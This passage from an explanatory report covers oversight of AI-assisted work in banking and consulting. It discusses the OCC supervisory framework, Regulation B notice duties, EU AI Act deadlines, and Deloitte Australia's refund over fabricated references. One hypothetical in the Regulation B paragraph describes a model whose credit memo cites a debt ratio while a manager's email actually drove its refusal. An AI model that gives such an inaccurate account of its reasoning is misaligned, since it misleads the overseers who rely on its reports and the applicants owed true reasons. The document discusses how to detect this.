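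Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, but suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This makes sense for credit memos, where a good average can hide a few costly mistakes. The framework doesn't specify a particular check or detection rate, so a bank still has to decide which checks to use and what detection rate is high enough.

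When an American lender refuses credit, Regulation B requires it to give the applicant specific reasons, either on request or in the refusal notice. The official commentary requires those reasons to reflect the factors the lender actually considered, so a good justification is not legally enough if something else caused the decision. If a model refused a loan because of a manager's email and its memo cited only the debt ratio, the memo could pass every check on its text and still lead the bank to give an inaccurate notice. Running the model on the file with and without the email would test whether the email affected the decision.

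### When the European duties start

The European Union's AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy and helping a court research or apply the law. The list does not include a lawyer's own research tool. Requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, automatic logging, suitable accuracy and effective human oversight.

The Digital Omnibus amendments postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. A European bank that uses a model to assess consumer loans therefore has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties, but other parts of the Act have earlier dates, and banking and data-protection law already applies. As in the American framework, a human overseer is useful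 only if they have the evidence and time to find a fault.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Banks rarely publish faulty internal memos, so finance has no equivalent of the court database. The most fully documented failure in professional services comes from consulting. In 2025 Deloitte Australia wrote a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on a computer system that applies penalties to people on welfare. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars.

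The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte would refund part of the fee. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, had found references to nonexistent academic works and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte confirmed that some references and footnotes were wrong. A corrected version disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI language model through Microsoft's Azure service. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

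Simple factual checks would have found these errors. A library search would have shown that the book doesn't exist, and a text search of the judgment would have shown that the quotation isn't in it. A support audit of the report alone would probably have missed both errors, for the same reason that it would miss an invented case. A required-step check would have helped only if the step was "open each source and confirm the reference", because the report would easily have passed a check for footnotes.

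A support audit would have been more useful once someone had found the false references. A reviewer could mark the invented works as unsupported and run the audit again. Recommendations that still had a complete route to real evidence would stand, and the rest would need new evidence or be removed. This would test the department's assurance about the recommendations, which readers otherwise have to accept without checking.

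Rudge raised a related doubt about the corrected version, which replaced some of the invented references with several real ones. This suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. His suspicion is reasonable, though a claim can be true even if its citation is wrong. A claim check could establish whether the new sources support the text, but not whether anyone had read them before writing the conclusions.
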